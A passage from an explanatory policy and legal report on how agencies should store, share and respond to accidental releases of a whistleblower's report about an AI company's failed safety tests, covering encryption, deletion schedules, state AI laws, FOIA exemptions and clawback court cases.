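When the report arrives, one person should give it a number and move the evaluator's name, contact details and job description to a separate file with its own encryption key. Investigators can then work from the numbered version. The rest of the report is still not anonymous, because the choice of tests and the writing style may point to the evaluator. But a thief or curious official who has only the main file will have to work out who the evaluator is. As in the chemical case, the keys should be kept where an intruder in the main system cannot reach them. A thief may keep encrypted files in the hope of reading them one day, so the agency should not store pages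 it does not need just because they are encrypted.

The courts' response to their own losses is a useful model for storing the hazardous transcripts. In September 2025 more than 20 federal courts announced that nobody could view sealed documents through the online system any longer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri (2025) uploads a placeholder, called a stub file, and tells readers to ask the court for the document itself. An agency's case file could likewise show that three pages exist and who holds them, while the pages themselves are kept in a safe or on a computer with no network connection.

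Working offline is slower. A weapons expert in another city would have to travel or wait for a courier, and in an urgent case somebody will be tempted to photograph the pages with a phone. The agency should arrange a secure reading room near its experts before it needs one.

An access log is useful only if it is kept long enough for someone to check it. The labour board deleted the DOGE accounts in August 2025, shortly after the assignments ended and before the auditors asked to see the systems. An agency that holds AI reports should keep account records until any investigation or retaliation claim is over. It should also store the log with an office that cannot open the reports, such as the inspector general's, so that an official who misuses a file cannot also erase the evidence.

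Logs can also be used against whistleblowers. In 2009, after learning that a reporter had internal documents about a medical device, the FDA's device centre asked its IT staff which scientists had opened a certain memo. The intake system for AI reports should therefore record what officials do with a report and as little as possible about where it came from.

The contractor's mistake at the FDA suggests that staff should mark every file as confidential before sending it outside the agency, and that the written order should state where the contractor may store the file and when to delete it. For AI reports, the agency should also ask whether the contractor works for any AI company.

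Asking a commercial AI model to summarise the 20 pages could send them to the company accused in the report. An investigator in a hurry may miss this risk because they don't think of a chatbot as a contractor. If the agency wants AI summaries, it should run a model on its own computers.

The last control is to set a date for deleting each report. The intruder reached the chemical security system in January 2024, six months after Congress let the programme's authority expire. The system could still have held submissions from as far back as 2007, including plants' first surveys of their chemicals, which had probably been out of date for years.

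However, a federal agency may destroy an AI report only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, and not while a request for the report is pending. The schedule can set different destruction dates for different parts of a file. The following arrangement would suit the invented report.

| Pages | Where to keep them | When to delete them, if the schedule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's identity and role (2) | Separate encrypted file | When the time for a retaliation claim has passed |
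| Test results (6) | Main case file | Last, or never, because they show what the government knew |
| Training methods (7) | Encrypted file that investigators open only if the case requires it | When the case closes |
| Hazardous transcripts (3) | Offline | When experts have written their assessment and no case needs the originals |
| Emails naming colleagues (2) | Copy without names in the main file, originals with the identity pages | When the case closes |

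### Reading documents at the company

An agency could avoid storing some documents by reading them on the company's premises. From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the state's AI act. Under the act, auditors can see everything they reasonably need, but the developer can make them read it on site and restrict their note-taking and copying. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, and the state routinely receives a redacted copy. Someone who broke into the state's computers would therefore probably find little of the underlying material.

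These restrictions may be tolerable for an auditor, who comes every year and gives an overall finding on compliance, but they would be much worse for an investigator. Without copies, an investigator might be unable to prove in court what a table of test scores showed. The company would see which files the investigator asked for, and if those files matched the attachments to an employee's report, it would know where to start looking for the source. A company that had broken its framework would also have time to alter the evidence.

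Before leaving, the investigator can compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character but does not reveal the contents. If the company later produces a different version, the codes will not match. A fingerprint cannot restore a deleted file, so the agency would also need a legal order requiring the company to preserve the originals.

For the invented report, the agency should keep its own copy of the six pages of test results, because its case depends on them. It could read any further details of the training methods on the company's premises. The evaluator's three pages of transcripts are the hardest to decide about, because they are the most dangerous to store and may be the only proof that a safeguard failed. The agency should keep them offline until the company is ordered to preserve its own copies.

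## Passing reports to other bodies and dealing with an accidental release

The office that receives a report may have to share it with other bodies. California's Attorney General can sue a company for violating its safety framework, but needs outside experts to judge the evaluator's three pages of hazardous transcripts. If the danger is legal, the report may have to go to legislators, because only they can change the law. Each recipient holds its copy under different rules, and the office can seldom get the pages back, so it should check how they will be protected before sending them.

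### What the state AI laws say about sharing

The California act requires officials only to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, safety and security before they share an employee's report. An official who thinks briefly about the training methods described in a 20-page report and then sends the whole report has probably complied. The act does not require anyone to tell the evaluator that the report was shared.

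The Illinois General Assembly copied the duty but applied it to fewer kinds of report. The act's sharing clause covers reports of critical safety incidents and does not mention employee reports. The evaluator found failed tests, which are not an incident under the act, so the Illinois Attorney General could not rely on the clause to pass the report on. But the clause does not forbid sharing, and the office could use its general powers instead.

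New York has the weakest duty before sharing, because its office "may consider" the same risks but does not have to. It has the clearest protection afterwards, because the New York State Senate's text exempts any report the office sends to another governmental entity from the state's Freedom of Information Law. The rest of the subdivision concerns incident reports and companies' risk summaries, so "any report" probably means any of those. An officer who had forwarded an employee's warning could still argue that the exemption covers it.

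| | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sharing clause name employee reports? | Yes | No | No |
| Possible recipients | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities |
| Must the sender weigh the risks? | Yes | Yes | No, it may |
| Does the law say that a shared copy stays exempt? | No, but the general exemption should cover copies at state agencies | No | Yes, under state law |

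California's AI clause exempts employee reports from the Public Records Act, but that act does not apply to the Legislature, which has its own Legislative Open Records Act. The exemptions in that second act, including one for letters to individual members, may well cover a report sent to the Legislature. A drafter could remove the doubt by naming both acts in the AI clause.

### Why a state exemption does not protect a federal copy

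If California's Attorney General sends the transcripts to a federal agency with weapons expertise, the agency's copy is subject to FOIA, and California's exemption does not apply to it. New York's rule that a shared report stays exempt would not protect a federal agency's copy either, because it refers only to New York's own records law. FOIA's Exemption 3 covers only information that federal statutes protect. The federal officer has to decide whether any of FOIA's nine exemptions applies, as if the evaluator had sent the transcripts directly.

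The transfer can strengthen the federal agency's case for withholding the pages in one respect. Exemption 7(D) protects confidential sources, which can include state agencies. If the Attorney General gives the pages in confidence to a federal law enforcement body, it can treat the Attorney General's office as a source, as well as the evaluator. In a criminal investigation, the exemption could then cover everything the office supplied.

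A state is also a "person" under Exemption 4, so California's Attorney General arguably becomes the submitter of any business information in the file. A federal officer required to give submitter notice could then send it to the Attorney General instead of the company. The company might still claim to be an indirect submitter, but the Attorney General would at least hear about the request and could warn the evaluator.

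### When does sharing waive an exemption?

In California, an agency generally waives an exemption by giving the record to a "member of the public", but that term doesn't include government staff acting in their official roles. Sending the report to a federal investigator therefore shouldn't waive any exemption.

Section 7921.505 of the Government Code also prevents waiver of the exemption when the recipient is a government agency that agrees to keep the material confidential, limits access to people its head has authorised in writing, and uses the information only for purposes consistent with existing law. A signed agreement on those terms takes little effort and gives the sender an answer if a requester later claims waiver.

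In *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a city did not waive attorney-client privilege when it released privileged documents by mistake, because waiver requires an intentional choice. The same reasoning should apply to an employee's AI report, though *Ardon* did not concern that kind of record.

Federal courts usually ask whether the information is already public through an official disclosure. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold reconnaissance photographs that an American ambassador had shown to members of the UN Security Council, because showing them to the delegates had not made them public. The same court held in 1979 that the Army had not waived an exemption by giving a memo to a member of Congress.

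Disclosure in a legal dispute can be just as limited. *FOIA Court Case Presentation Materials* (2026) describes a 2025 ruling, *Pearce v. Department of the Army*, about an employee who had received privileged documents while pursuing a discrimination complaint. A Washington trial judge held that the Army could still withhold them under FOIA. If an evaluator received agency records in a retaliation case, the agency might likewise still be able to withhold them from everyone else.

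The D.C. Circuit held in 1999 that recordings the government had played at a public trial lost their protection from disclosure. If an agency puts the evaluator's table of test scores into a public court filing, it should therefore expect to release that table to anyone who asks, but it can still withhold the training methods if it kept them out of the filing.

### What an agreement between agencies should say

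The sender should decide first how much the recipient needs. Weapons experts can assess the three transcripts without the evaluator's name, the emails or the training methods. An agreement for those pages might read as follows:

> The Department receives these three pages in confidence, to assess whether they would help someone make a weapon. Only the people named in the annex may read them. The Department will not share them further without the Attorney General's written consent. It will tell the Attorney General within one working day if anyone requests the pages or if it loses control of them. It will also tell the Attorney General before it contacts any company about them. It will return or delete the pages when the assessment ends, unless the law requires it to keep them.

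The first sentence gives the Department evidence for claiming Exemption 7(D). The promise to call before contacting a company protects the evaluator, because an officer who does not know where the pages came from might otherwise send the company a routine notice. An annex should also list the exemptions the Department expects to use, so that the two agencies find any gap before the transfer.

If no FOIA exemption covers a page, the federal agency must release it, even if it has agreed to keep it confidential. When the parties cannot identify a good exemption, the experts should travel to California to read the pages.

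### Legislators

A legislator can do more with a report than most other officials can, but is harder to hold to a promise of secrecy, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from being sued or prosecuted over their legislative acts. FOIA does not apply to Congress.

The limits of that protection come largely from a court case about the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the papers at a subcommittee meeting and placed the rest in the record. The next year, the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected the senator and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging private publication of the papers. In 1979 the Court allowed a scientist to sue Senator William Proxmire over a press release and newsletters that mocked the scientist's research.

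A senator could therefore read the evaluator's seven pages on training methods aloud at a hearing, and the company could not sue over it. Putting the same pages in a newsletter would be riskier. Courts still protect committee work strongly. In July 2026, according to the legal publisher Justia, the D.C. Circuit rejected a chief executive's suit against senators over a subpoena, a hearing and a vote to hold the executive in contempt. The senators' alleged motives did not affect the outcome.

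Under Senate rules, a senator who discloses the Senate's confidential business can face expulsion, and a staff member can lose their job. In the House, a committee must authorise the release of evidence it took in executive session (a closed meeting). But House rules generally give every member access to a committee's records, so a chair cannot guarantee that only their own staff will see the file.

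Someone sending a report to Congress should first speak to a committee investigator and ask how the committee will classify and store it. A letter to a member's ordinary office is less safe because these offices help constituents by forwarding their letters to the agency concerned. By forwarding the report, a well-meaning caseworker could create a copy that is subject to FOIA. The House's Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds trains members' staff to avoid such mistakes.

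A protected report can still become news. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported on a letter in which whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley publicly criticised the agreements when the story appeared. The SEC's duty to hide a whistleblower's identity binds its own staff, so it does not cover copies held by lawyers, legislators or the whistleblowers themselves.

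Publication put pressure on the company and did limited harm, because the press accounts did not name the employees and the allegations concerned contracts, not training methods or weapons. An evaluator who plans to send a legislator a copy could write the main report knowing that it might be published, and give names and hazardous details only to the agency.

### Can a court make a requester give the pages back?

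Suppose instead that a federal agency means to release the six pages of test results to a journalist, but an officer attaches the wrong file and the journalist also receives the seven pages on training methods. Whether a court will order a clawback depends partly on where the case is heard.

In Washington, the main decision is *Human Rights Defense Center v. United States Park Police* (Pillard, 2025). A group that reports on prisons had asked for records of legal claims against the Park Police. The agency meant to hide the claimants' names but missed two. A trial judge ordered the group not to share or use those two names, relying on courts' inherent power to manage their cases.

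The D.C. Circuit cancelled the order. A court's inherent power covers what it needs to function, such as punishing contempt or disciplining lawyers, and the judges found that this order served mainly to fill a gap in FOIA. The government pointed out that a party in an ordinary lawsuit can recall privileged documents it hands over by mistake. Pillard replied that Congress could have written a similar rule into FOIA but had not. The agency also could not gain a power to recall documents just because the requester had sued over its delay.

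The Tenth Circuit, in Denver, had reached the opposite result in 2022, when it upheld an order in *Rocky Mountain Wild v. U.S. Forest Service* telling a requester to return or destroy documents released by mistake. Americans for Prosperity Foundation says in *D.C. Circuit Rules “Clawback” Orders Foreclosed by the FOIA* that the Tenth Circuit gave the question little serious analysis. The foundation opposes clawbacks, but its criticism is fair on the main point, since the Tenth Circuit did not consider the limits on inherent power that decided the D.C. Circuit case. Blutstein (2025) notes in *Monthly Roundup* that the D.C. Circuit gave the earlier ruling no weight. An agency in Colorado can still rely on the Tenth Circuit's ruling.

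In the Park Police decision, the court did not say whether the First Amendment forbids clawbacks, or what should happen when a separate law prohibits disclosure, as with classified documents. Both questions arose in the next case.

### The gun owners' 115 pages

Gun Owners of America had asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) for records about the monitoring of firearm purchases. According to the government's *Brief for Appellees* (Shumate, Pirro and colleagues, 2025), the bureau sent thousands of documents in 13 monthly batches. The last batch, sent in September 2023, was a 115-page file. Because of a file-naming error, the bureau attached a version in which the passages it meant to hide were marked with red boxes but still readable.

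The requesters told ATF about the mistake. ATF sent a corrected file and asked them to delete the first one. They did not reply, although they later told the court that they would destroy the personal information. They wanted to keep some of the rest, including material about how ATF chose people to investigate.

In July 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the requesters to set the unredacted passages aside and not to share or use them. She held that FOIA itself gave her authority to make a fair order, and did not rely on the court's inherent power. She also held that the Park Police ruling did not control the case, because the requesters accepted that the information was exempt. A federal law also restricted disclosure of the gun-tracing data in the passages.

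*Brief of Amicus Curiae Americans for Prosperity Foundation* (Mulvey, 2025) disputes each of these grounds. It argues that FOIA gives courts power to make agencies release records but does not mention using that power against a requester. It also distinguishes laws that restrict the public from laws that restrict only officials. Federal law can punish a private person for publishing certain classified information, but the gun-tracing law places no duty on people who receive the data.

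That distinction would matter a great deal to an AI company. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal employees to disclose the seven pages but does not forbid a journalist to have them. On Mulvey's view, the Act could not justify a clawback. Jackson's view might allow one because the Act is a separate legal ban on disclosure, although not an Exemption 3 statute like the one she relied on. Mulvey's reading is more convincing, because a law requiring an official to keep a secret does not obviously apply to what others do after the official fails to keep it.

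Press groups objected to Jackson's order as a prior restraint, a government order that stops someone from publishing. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Gun Owners of America v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (2025) explains their concern about incentives. If clawbacks are available only once a requester has sued, agencies have a reason to wait for a lawsuit before releasing anything, and reporters have a reason not to sue. Jackson had rejected the constitutional argument because the requesters had no right to the exempt material.

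On appeal, the government argued on narrow grounds rather than defending clawbacks in general. In December 2025 ATF deliberately released the contested material, redacting only the personal information. Shumate and colleagues then argued that the court had nothing left to decide about that material, and that the requesters could not complain about an order to destroy personal information they had offered to destroy. According to Courthouse News Service's *Gunowners rip ATF clawback order for unredacted document* (2026), the government's lawyer also told the court at the hearing that the accidental release might leave ATF unable to protect the same information in future cases.

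The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) gave each side ten minutes at that hearing, held on January 29, 2026. Two of the three judges had decided the Park Police case. Courthouse News Service reported that the judges seemed sceptical that they could reverse Jackson. The government had said it would not oppose cancelling the part of Jackson's order about the contested material. If the court did that, the order would offer little support to an agency trying to recover business secrets. Anyone relying on the order should check for a later ruling.

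### What is still possible without a clawback

After an accidental release, the agency can always ask the recipient to destroy the sensitive material. The gun owners would not give up everything, but they readily agreed to destroy birth dates, Social Security numbers and the identities of informants. A journalist may likewise agree to delete training methods that add nothing to a story about failed safety tests. A request to delete only those pages is more likely to succeed than a demand for the whole file.

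The company itself may also be able to sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which covers a person who discloses or uses a trade secret knowing, or having reason to know, that they acquired it by accident or mistake. A prompt letter from the agency makes it hard for the recipient to deny knowing this. A court would probably be more willing to stop a rival developer from using the seven pages than to stop a newspaper from describing them. In *The Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper did not have to pay damages for printing a rape victim's name, which a sheriff's department had mistakenly left in a report in its press room.

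In 2004 a California appeals court said that a secret could survive being posted online if the posting was obscure or brief enough that competitors did not generally learn of it. The case concerned a program for unlocking DVDs, which had spread too widely across the internet to still be secret. If the seven pages were on an agency's website for two hours and the log shows one download, the company has a reasonable case that they are still secret. It has almost no case once a news site has published them in full.

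The law treats a deliberate leak differently from a mistake. The agency can discipline the official responsible, and prosecutors can bring charges under the Trade Secrets Act if the official knowingly broke the rules. Federal whistleblower law may protect an employee who released the six pages because managers had suppressed the warning. It does not cover public disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits, so someone who released the training methods would have a weaker defence. Investigators should work without knowing the evaluator's identity, because otherwise their inquiry will create new records that could expose it.

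### The first 72 hours

Suppose the agency emails the wrong file to the journalist at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday and notices at once.

| Hours after discovery | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | The officer disables any download link, stops the file from going onto the agency's website, and saves the email and access logs. A second person compares the file with the version the agency had approved. |
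| 1–2 | The officer telephones the journalist, then sends a written request and the corrected file. |
| 2–3 | The officer tells the evaluator's lawyer which pages went out and when the company will hear about it. |
| 4–6 | The agency's lawyer calls the company's lawyer and describes the pages. |
| 6–24 | Staff look for copies online and ask websites, search engines and web archives to remove them. The agency warns any other office that holds the report. |
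| 24–48 | The agency's lawyers decide whether a court in that region could order a clawback. If the journalist has refused to delete the pages, the officer asks about the most damaging passages only. |
| 48–72 | The officer records what happened, and the agency decides how it will answer the next request for the same pages. |

Security and privacy staff should join within the first hour, because they may have their own reporting deadlines. Speed matters most if the journalist used a service such as MuckRock, which publishes agencies' replies online unless the user has arranged to keep them private.

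The letter to the journalist should be short and should not threaten anyone:

> Pages 9 to 15 of the file we emailed at 9 a.m. contain business information that we had decided to withhold. We sent them by mistake. Please delete those pages and tell us whether anyone else has received them. You may use the rest. We have attached a corrected file.

The agency should tell the evaluator's lawyer about the release before it tells the company, because the company may start checking who opened the documents as soon as it finds out. Two hours' notice gives the lawyer enough time to save evidence for a retaliation claim and warn the agency about anything in the documents that could identify the evaluator. The agency should not wait much longer than that to tell the company. The journalist may call the company for comment that afternoon, and the company has to act before the documents spread if it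 wants to protect its secret in court.

On that call, the agency's lawyer should describe the subject of the pages and offer a contact for questions. The lawyer should not explain how the agency obtained the pages or send the agency's copy, which may contain a version number or download date. The call is also a good time to remind the company that the law forbids retaliation against protected whistleblowers and to ask it to preserve its records.

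Finally, the agency must decide how to answer the next person who requests the same pages. If the journalist has deleted them and nobody has published them, the agency can argue that they are still confidential, and its best evidence will be its record of the mistake and its quick response. But the agency may lose, because the D.C. Circuit has said that releasing a record to one FOIA requester is effectively releasing it to the world. If a newspaper has already published the pages, the agency should stop withholding what was printed and focus on protecting the passages that remain secret, especially any that could identify the evaluator.
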